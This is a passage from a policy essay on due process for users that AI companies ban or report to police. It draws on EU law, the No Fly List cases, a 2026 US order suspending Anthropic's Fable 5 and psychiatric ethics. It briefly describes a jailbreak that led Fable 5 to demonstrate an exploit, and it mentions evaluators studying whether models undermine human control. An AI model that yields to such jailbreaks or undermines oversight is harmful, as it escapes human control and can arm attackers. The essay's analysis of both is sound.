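Social media gives some idea of what stronger appeal rights could achieve. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed to them. In the first half of 2025, outside bodies overturned the platforms' decisions in 52% of the disputes they closed about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. People probably take their strongest cases to an outside body, so independence may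 not explain the whole difference, but the companies' own reviews evidently miss many mistakes.

Account suspensions are harder for outsiders to review. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the certified bodies, says in its *Transparency Report* (2026) that in the vast majority of suspension cases, platforms don't provide the content it needs to reach its own judgment. Its representative, Hughes, told Courthouse News that the platforms often blame "operational limitations". An outside reviewer of a ChatGPT ban would depend on OpenAI in the same way, because only OpenAI and perhaps the user would have the conversation.

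The Digital Services Act also requires hosting services to inform the authorities when they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. It requires companies to give users reasons for suspensions but not for these reports. A European user could therefore be told why they lost an account and never learn that the company had also contacted the police.

### Automated decisions about people

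The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, applies to chatbots whatever kind of service they are. Under Article 22, people have a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way (GDPR.eu, *Art. 22 GDPR Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*). The exceptions are decisions based on explicit consent, necessary for a contract or authorized by law. Ireland's Data Protection Commission explains in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* that a company relying on an exception must still have safeguards, which may include human intervention.

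A single refused question or a switch to a weaker model probably isn't significant enough. A freelancer banned from the tool she works with has a stronger claim. But the company could answer that it couldn't provide the service without automating the decision, or that an employee approved the ban. In the second case, a court would have to decide whether the employee had really made a judgment.

In a case before the Amsterdam court of appeal, Uber had told several drivers that it was deactivating their accounts for fraud. The drivers lost substantial income, and Uber had no personal contact with them, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the judgment. The court found the human reviews merely symbolic, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam court of appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*. The court also refused to let Uber cite trade secrets to withhold information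 relevant to explaining the decisions. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million over automated suspensions between 2020 and 2022, according to the OECD's *Uber Fined €825 Million for Automated Driver Account Suspensions Without Due Process* (2026).

In 2023, the EU's highest court ruled that a German agency's credit score could itself be an automated decision if lenders relied on it heavily. By the same reasoning, an AI company might not escape the EU's rule on automated decisions by having a reviewer confirm almost every flag from a classifier.

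These judgments concerned people's livelihoods and credit, so courts may not extend them to chatbot users. EU officials have also considered weakening the rule on automated decisions. *The Digital Omnibus*, an analysis by the digital-rights network EDRi, reports that a draft compromise among EU governments dropped that proposal.

### The No Fly List and secret reasons

Companies' one serious argument for saying little about a ban is that an explanation could teach attackers how to avoid the next one. The US government used a similar argument to defend the No Fly List, which bars airlines from carrying suspected terrorists.

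In *Latif v. Holder*, Ayman Latif, a disabled Marine veteran, and 12 other Americans who had been turned away from flights challenged the procedure for getting off the No Fly List. They could complain to the Department of Homeland Security, but its reply would neither confirm nor deny that they were on the list. The government said that revealing people's status or the reasons for it would endanger national security.

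In June 2014 Judge Anna Brown ruled this procedure unconstitutional. People who did not know the accusation could not correct it, and the government needed only reasonable suspicion to list them. She ordered the government to tell the plaintiffs whether they were on the list and to give them enough of the reasons to reply meaningfully. The government could still protect real secrets case by case, for example by summarizing the evidence or showing it to a lawyer with a security clearance.

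That October the government told seven of the 13 that they were not on the list. In 2015 it adopted a procedure that lets Americans who have been refused boarding learn their status and sometimes receive an unclassified summary of the reasons. In 2019 an appeals court accepted this procedure for the remaining plaintiffs, although the government had withheld some of its reasons and refused them a live hearing.

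In another case, secrecy hid an official's mistake. Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, was arrested at San Francisco airport in January 2005 when she tried to board a flight. After years of litigation, the government admitted that an FBI agent had put her on the No Fly List by filling out a form incorrectly. She could not have pointed out the error, because she had never seen the form.

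The government's argument for secrecy was weakest for no-fly status, which people can check by trying to board a plane. A banned chatbot user likewise already knows about the ban, and telling them which messages caused it reveals little more, because they wrote the messages. Explaining how the company detected them reveals more. If the company says it linked two accounts through a payment card, for example, the user can switch to another card.

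The companies could make a stronger case by arguing that an attacker can open many accounts, vary the wording and use the explanations to learn what gets through, which a passenger can't do as easily. This may justify a vague answer to a new, unverified account that looks automated, but it is a poor reason to refuse an explanation to someone who has paid under her own name for two years. The company could ask other users to verify their identity before it gives them details. Complete secrecy would also hide mistakes, as Anthropic's plan for a hidden safeguard on Fable 5 might have done.

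The new procedure is also limited because the No Fly List, like intent screening, rests on predictions about what people might do. A passenger can correct a false statement about a trip to Yemen, but can't disprove a prediction that the government has drawn from accurate facts.

### What a real appeal needs

A user whose request goes to a weaker model doesn't need a hearing, because a notice and a way to report the mistake are enough. A user who loses an account over suspected intent needs more. No AI Lockout asks for clear reasons, human review, warnings where appropriate, access to data and a path back. Those are sensible demands, but a company could meet them with a reviewer who approves nearly every ban. Commitment law and the No Fly List cases suggest a somewhat different minimum:

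1. A specific accusation. The company names the rule and the messages or actions that broke it. It may hide its detection methods, but it has to give the user enough to answer.
2. The record. The user gets the whole conversation, including the model's replies, and can add documents or an explanation.
3. A burden on the company. It has to show good evidence of a harmful purpose, and it can't count the user's anger or denial as part of that evidence.
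4. A new reviewer. Someone who did not impose the ban reads the conversation before seeing the classifier's score, and has the power to reverse the decision. If the company withholds evidence from the user, an independent person should be able to see it.
5. A deadline and written reasons. A freelancer with a contract due on Friday gains little from winning in a month.
6. A real correction. The company restores the account, deletes the mistaken flag and any notes based on it, and tells anyone to whom it passed the accusation.

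Permanent bans also need periodic review, since a message sent at 17 is weak evidence about the same person at 25. The company should start the review itself, as English hospitals must do for detained patients who don't apply for one.

The police may need time before a company tells someone it has referred them, because a warning could help a real attacker destroy evidence or act sooner. The company could delay the notice until the police have finished, and it could set a date for reconsidering the delay.

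Reviewing appeals properly would cost money. If Anthropic had spent 20 minutes on each of the 398,000 appeals in early 2026, it would have needed about 150 full-time reviewers. An easier procedure would also attract more appeals, some of them from spammers. But many bans concern matters such as a user's location, which staff can check quickly, so the company could reserve the longer review for people it suspects of planning harm.

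## Who should hold the power to classify

Even a fair appeal depends on someone's definition of a dangerous user. If that definition covers all exploit writing, a penetration tester can prove every fact in her favor and still lose. Whoever writes the definition therefore has more power than whoever hears the appeal. Companies, governments, professions and independent bodies all have some claim to writing it, and each tends to do it badly in a different way.

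### Companies

AI companies know their models, see the traffic and can act quickly. After the US government objected to a jailbreak of Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic trained a new classifier in under three weeks. A regulator that had to draft a rule and consult the public would usually need months. A company can also correct its mistakes quickly, as Anthropic did with everyday biology questions.

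A company's commercial interests can make it more lenient or more strict. Blocking a paying customer loses revenue, but blocking someone who wants to train a rival model protects it. Liability can likewise lead to too little reporting or too much. Giansante, in *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap*, argues that companies will tend to do nothing if they choose their own thresholds for calling the police and face no penalty for choosing badly. Banks, by contrast, have a legal duty to report suspected money laundering. Giansante's argument fits OpenAI's decision not to call the police in June 2025, but the lawsuits since then have given the company a reason to report too many people. In both periods, OpenAI had to weigh the risk to itself, which may be a poor guide to how many mistakes the public would accept.

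Companies also lack a mandate. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, observes that regulating how people use AI requires companies to monitor users and judge their intent, which makes them gatekeepers for strategically important technology. A business can reasonably claim the right to choose its customers when those it rejects can go to a competitor. But few companies offer the most capable models, and Anthropic and OpenAI exclude many of the same people, such as engineers in Iran and biologists without an institutional affiliation. The companies' choices can then affect these people much as a law would.

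### The June 2026 order

An elected government has a better claim than a company does to decide who is too dangerous to use a technology. It also has intelligence that companies can't see, and it can set rules that bind all of them. Anthropic accepts part of this argument. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government should be able to block unsafe models under a law that sets out a fair, transparent process. Anthropic published it on the day the government blocked two of its models without such a process.

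Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, it received a Commerce Department letter ordering it to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* says the company reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. On June 26, Commerce allowed a list of approved organizations to use Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

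*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) relays the government's reasons as described by David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. By his account, a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a jailbreak that Sacks connected with the "operability of a cyber weapon". The administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls as a last resort when Anthropic refused. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026) reports that the letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also cited the risk that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models.

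If Sacks was right about the jailbreak, the government had good reason to act within days. Anthropic disputed his account, saying the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. Amazon's report included one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, and Anthropic found that all eight other models it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its small model Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but the government did not publicly identify a specific threat that would contradict it.

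Security researchers largely took Anthropic's side. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organized an open letter asking the administration to reverse the order, and that nearly 150 security leaders signed it. According to SC Media, the signers considered models like Mythos "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. They feared that AI companies would remove abilities defenders rely on while Chinese developers kept them. The signers had a stake in the outcome because they wanted these tools for their own work, but they also knew what an ordinary code review looks like. Anthropic had asked one expert to assess the jailbreak, and the administration answered that expert with the label "radical Democrat", which had no bearing on whether the assessment was correct.

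### Nationality as a stand-in for danger

The order treated nationality as a sign of danger. It exempted only US citizens and lawful permanent residents, so it covered about 96% of the world's population. That included nearly every Chinese or Russian intelligence officer, but also French hospital engineers and Anthropic's foreign researchers. Rozenshtein points out that barring those researchers could remove people the company needed to fix the problem.

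The order was also unlikely to stop the officers it was aimed at. Anthropic already refused to serve China and Russia, so an officer there would have had to hide his location to use Fable 5. Someone prepared to do that could also use an American's account. The order would have let an American criminal keep using the model if Anthropic had been able to tell its users apart.

Officials may never have believed that foreigners as a group were dangerous. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes an official who told Axios that the administration had first tried to get Anthropic to pause the release. Export law gave Commerce power over foreigners but no similar power over Americans, so restricting access by nationality may have been the quickest legal way to shut the model down for everyone. If so, the government chose whom to restrict based on its legal powers rather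 than on evidence about users.

Even those powers were doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Lutnick's letter cited a rule about military intelligence users from a short list of countries, then applied it to foreigners from everywhere. Showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can legally count as an export, but only if the technology is "released". Someone who chats with Fable 5 never receives the model's code or weights, the numbers that make it work. Commerce could reply that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation. The essay finds this unconvincing, because the same rules don't count handing over a finished program as a release of its source code, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct that code. A lawsuit filed on June 23 made a similar argument against the order.

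Nationality lost its importance within two weeks, when the June 26 letter allowed foreign employees of Anthropic and the approved organizations to use Mythos 5. Commerce had begun to trust people because of their employer, much as the companies do in their verification programs. But other businesses had already taken notice of the earlier order. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's note to clients, advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls that check users' nationality. To obey another such order without suspending access for everyone, a company might have to check every user's passport in advance.

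Governments can also use a power like this against companies they dislike. The Pentagon had already labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says it isn't clear why the government singled out Anthropic's models. Retaliation is one possible explanation, but OpenAI also limited the release of GPT-5.6 on June 26 at the government's request, so officials may have been worried about powerful models in general. Without published criteria, outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

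### Secret rules and chosen partners

Ten days before the order, President Trump had told agencies to design a voluntary framework for testing advanced models before release. The White House said it had finished the framework by the August 1 deadline but wouldn't disclose its contents (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The government had reportedly told its own evaluators to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). Such reports could have helped the public judge whether Fable 5 was unusually dangerous.

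A nonprofit group sued for the documents in September. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that the executive branch is now choosing which customers get access to AI as well as which models companies can release. In October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that one was the seven-page framework and 28 were messages telling AI companies which "trusted partners" could use a model before its release. The government said it had taken the names from confidential customer lists and that disclosure could seriously damage national security.

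Some of this secrecy is reasonable, since a water company, for example, may not want attackers to know that it is urgently looking for flaws in its systems. But the government could publish how it chooses partners without naming them. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* illustrates the danger with a hypothetical case in which the government secretly approves the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election, but not the Democratic National Committee. Nobody has shown that this happened, but under the present rules outsiders could not easily find out if it had.

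Critics of tiered access object that it concentrates power in the chosen partners even when the selection isn't corrupt. A large firm with Mythos 5 can find flaws in its own products months before a smaller competitor can. The usual defense is that billions of people rely on software from a few large firms, so repairing that software first protects the most people. That justifies giving those firms a head start on urgent repairs, but not withholding the model from everyone else once the repairs are done.

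The partners also gain influence over the rules. Amazon, which reported the jailbreak, is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. It is now helping Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and others write a scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is. Their draft rates a jailbreak by the abilities it adds beyond existing tools, the range of attacks it helps with, the effort needed to use it and how easily others could discover it. These criteria are sensible, and Amazon's finding would have scored low on added abilities. But the companies writing the scale would benefit if it led the government to intervene less often.

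Smaller developers have less say. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the companies that have read the government's framework are large and open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. A new company can't easily design a model or a user-screening system to meet rules it hasn't seen.

### Europe's ban on predicting crime

A government can also limit the grounds on which anyone may classify people. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned using AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or on personality traits and characteristics. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict their behavior. The act's preamble lists nationality, birthplace, debt and type of car as examples of such characteristics. The ban doesn't apply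 to AI that supports a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to a crime.

A system that labeled users as likely hackers based on their age and country would be close to what the law describes. A message that names a victim and a date is a verifiable fact, so using AI to help a reviewer assess it is much easier to defend. Many flagged conversations fall between these cases. A long story about a massacre, for example, is a fact about the user but may have no link to any crime.

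The ban can apply to private companies, but it probably affects few of their decisions about access. In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission said the ban can cover companies that act on behalf of law enforcement or that have to assess the risk of crime to meet a legal duty. It generally doesn't cover a company that profiles customers to protect its own business and predicts crime only incidentally. Under that reading, OpenAI could probably give a user a more cautious answer without breaking the law, but screening users mainly to give names to the police would be riskier. The guidelines don't bind the courts, which may read the ban more broadly.

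If a European country required AI companies to look for dangerous users and report them, the companies' screening could fall under the ban. They would then need verifiable facts before reporting anyone, which would be a useful protection. A nationality rule written by an official can do as much harm as a biased classifier, but the ban wouldn't cover it because the ban applies only to predictions made by AI. Lutnick's order didn't involve such a prediction.

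### Professions and the Goldwater Rule

Professions can discipline members who break their rules, even when an employer or a government approves of the conduct. American psychiatrists adopted one such rule after an embarrassing episode in 1964, when the magazine *Fact* asked more than 12,000 psychiatrists whether Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for president, was psychologically fit for the office. About 2,400 replied, and 1,189 said he was unfit. Some diagnosed him with conditions such as paranoia without having examined him. Goldwater sued the magazine for libel and won $75,000 in punitive damages.

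In 1973 the American Psychiatric Association adopted what is now called the Goldwater Rule, which lets psychiatrists discuss mental health in general but forbids them to give a professional opinion about a public figure unless they have examined the person and have permission to speak. Critics argue that the rule keeps experts silent when a leader is dangerous, and that years of public behavior can reveal more than an hour's interview. They have a point about behavior, but anyone can report that a politician has threatened people. A psychiatric label adds an inference about his mind, which the public may mistake for a medical finding.

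The rule concerns public statements about public figures, so it doesn't forbid a psychiatrist from privately advising OpenAI about a flagged chat. The reasons for it still apply, since the psychiatrist hasn't met the user and the user hasn't agreed to an assessment. An emergency can justify a judgment from text alone, but the expert should keep to what the text supports. The expert can usefully point out that a message names a school and a date, but calling the user a psychopath would be diagnosing a stranger.

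Professional discipline can also come too late. James Grigson was one of the psychiatrists who testified against Thomas Barefoot, whom Texas executed in 1984. Grigson kept giving similar testimony for years. The American Psychiatric Association expelled him in 1995 for diagnosing defendants he hadn't examined and claiming certainty about what they would do.

Expelling individuals doesn't help if most of a profession is wrong, as American psychiatrists were about homosexuality, which they classified as a mental disorder until a vote in 1973. An international body may see the mistake but be unable to correct it. The World Psychiatric Association, for example, had no power over Soviet hospitals.

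### Szasz and the conflict between healing and control

Thomas Szasz, a Hungarian-born American psychiatrist, argued in *The Myth of Mental Illness* (1961) and later books that "mental illness" is mostly a name for problems in living. He also distinguished psychiatrists hired by their patients, who can fire them, from psychiatrists in state hospitals, who work for the state even when it wants to keep a patient who wants to leave. Szasz thought that calling both jobs treatment hid the fact that the state's psychiatrist might be acting against the patient. He concluded that states should abolish involuntary commitment.

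Most psychiatrists reject that conclusion. Some people with severe psychosis refuse treatment, recover after receiving it and are glad somebody intervened. But the conflict Szasz described exists even if schizophrenia is a real illness. The doctors at Ionia both treated patients and decided whether to release them, so a patient who admitted to angry thoughts might get better care or another year inside. Forensic psychiatrists in the United States accept part of his argument. Under their professional guidelines, they should generally not act as expert witnesses about patients they treat.

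Experts who only review flagged chats don't treat anyone, so they don't face quite the same conflict. Their position is also clearer than a hospital doctor's, because they work for the company and users have no reason to think otherwise. But ChatGPT combines the two roles. It may respond sympathetically to a frightened user and recommend professional help while OpenAI's systems check the same conversation for signs of violence. Specialists advise the company on both supporting distressed users and recognizing dangerous ones.

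A psychologist might make ChatGPT's replies more comforting, which leads users to confide more, and then use what they confide to improve the criteria for calling the police. Even if every step were well meant, users would be confiding in something that felt like a counselor but could lead to a police visit. OpenAI could reduce the conflict by giving the two jobs to different experts and by telling users, before they confide anything, when staff may read a conversation and pass it on. Some users would then say less, as patients may have done after American states required therapists to warn potential victims. That is a real drawback, but keeping users ignorant so that they incriminate themselves would be a bad way to avoid it.

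### Outside experts and embedded evaluators

An independent panel would have no stake in selling subscriptions or running a police force. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. According to Giansante, they reportedly discussed letting Canadian experts assess flagged ChatGPT conversations and decide whether the police needed to know.

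The panel's usefulness would depend on which conversations it received. If OpenAI sent only the cases it wanted to report, the panel could prevent some false alarms, but it would not have seen Jesse Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025, because OpenAI had decided not to report her. To catch such mistakes, the panel would also need cases OpenAI had closed without reporting, or at least a sample of those close to the threshold. More outsiders would then read the private conversations of people, most of whom are harmless.

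The panel would also have to work quickly. OpenAI would still need to call the police itself if someone seemed about to attack, so the panel would mainly help with ambiguous cases that can wait a day or two. Its members would face the same pressure as OpenAI's staff to report too many people. Fixed terms and legal protection for honest mistakes would make it easier for them to decide against reporting a harmless person.

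Anthropic and OpenAI have already let outsiders into their offices for a different purpose. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Anthropic says its evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company. METR will publish its findings about the risks of Anthropic's models.

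OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes one of them, under which six people will spend four months studying whether OpenAI's models try to undermine human control. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but says they fall short of Altman's pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

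These evaluators assess models and companies' safety practices. They don't decide whether a user was dangerous, and their reports won't restore anyone's account. But a company could use the same arrangement to audit intent screening, by letting an outside team draw a random sample of bans and referrals and read the full records. Apollo's right under its agreement to tell the public about the conditions and limits of its work is worth copying, because a company might otherwise advertise an audit without mentioning that the auditors saw only cases the company had selected.

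An auditor's independence is also limited, because the company controls the records and can decline to renew its agreement with an auditor it finds troublesome. A law guaranteeing access would protect auditors better than a contract.

### Splitting the work

No candidate is good at every part of the job, so it makes sense to divide it. The Atlantic Council proposes such a division for decisions to restrict a model. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already tests advanced models, would assess the danger. The Commerce office that enforces export controls could restrict a model only after receiving a written finding from the center. In an emergency, Congress would see the finding within 48 hours, and the restriction would expire after 30 days unless the government produced new evidence.

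A similar division could work for decisions about users.

| Task | Who could do it | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Writing definitions for police referrals | Legislature, with advice from professions | The consequences involve state power |
| Writing definitions for refusals and fallbacks | Company, in published rules | Models change quickly and mistakes are milder |
| Applying the definitions | Company staff | They have the records and can act at once |
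| Hearing appeals against bans | Outside body | It has no earlier decision to defend |
| Auditing errors | A separate outside body | It can check cases nobody appealed |

The auditor should be separate from the appeal body, which would otherwise be checking its own decisions. An appeal body also learns only about people who complain, whereas an auditor can sample users who gave up, users who never knew the company had reported them, and users the company wrongly passed as harmless.

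Dividing the work costs money and can let everyone avoid blame. If screening missed an attack, legislators could say the company had misapplied their definition, and the company could answer that the definition was too narrow. Written reasons for each decision would help an investigator find out which was true.

Separate offices also give no protection if they all answer to the same people. Petro Grigorenko's case went through investigators, psychiatrists and a judge, and none of them stopped it. An appeal body whose members the company appoints, or an auditor whose budget a minister can cut after an embarrassing report, may be just as compliant. Appointments and funding therefore have to be separate too.

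Time limits are useful, but a 30-day limit would not have shortened Fable 5's suspension, which lasted nineteen days. The requirement for a written finding could have made more difference, because officials would have had to explain, before cutting anyone off, why a rule about military intelligence officers from a few countries should apply to nearly everyone on Earth.
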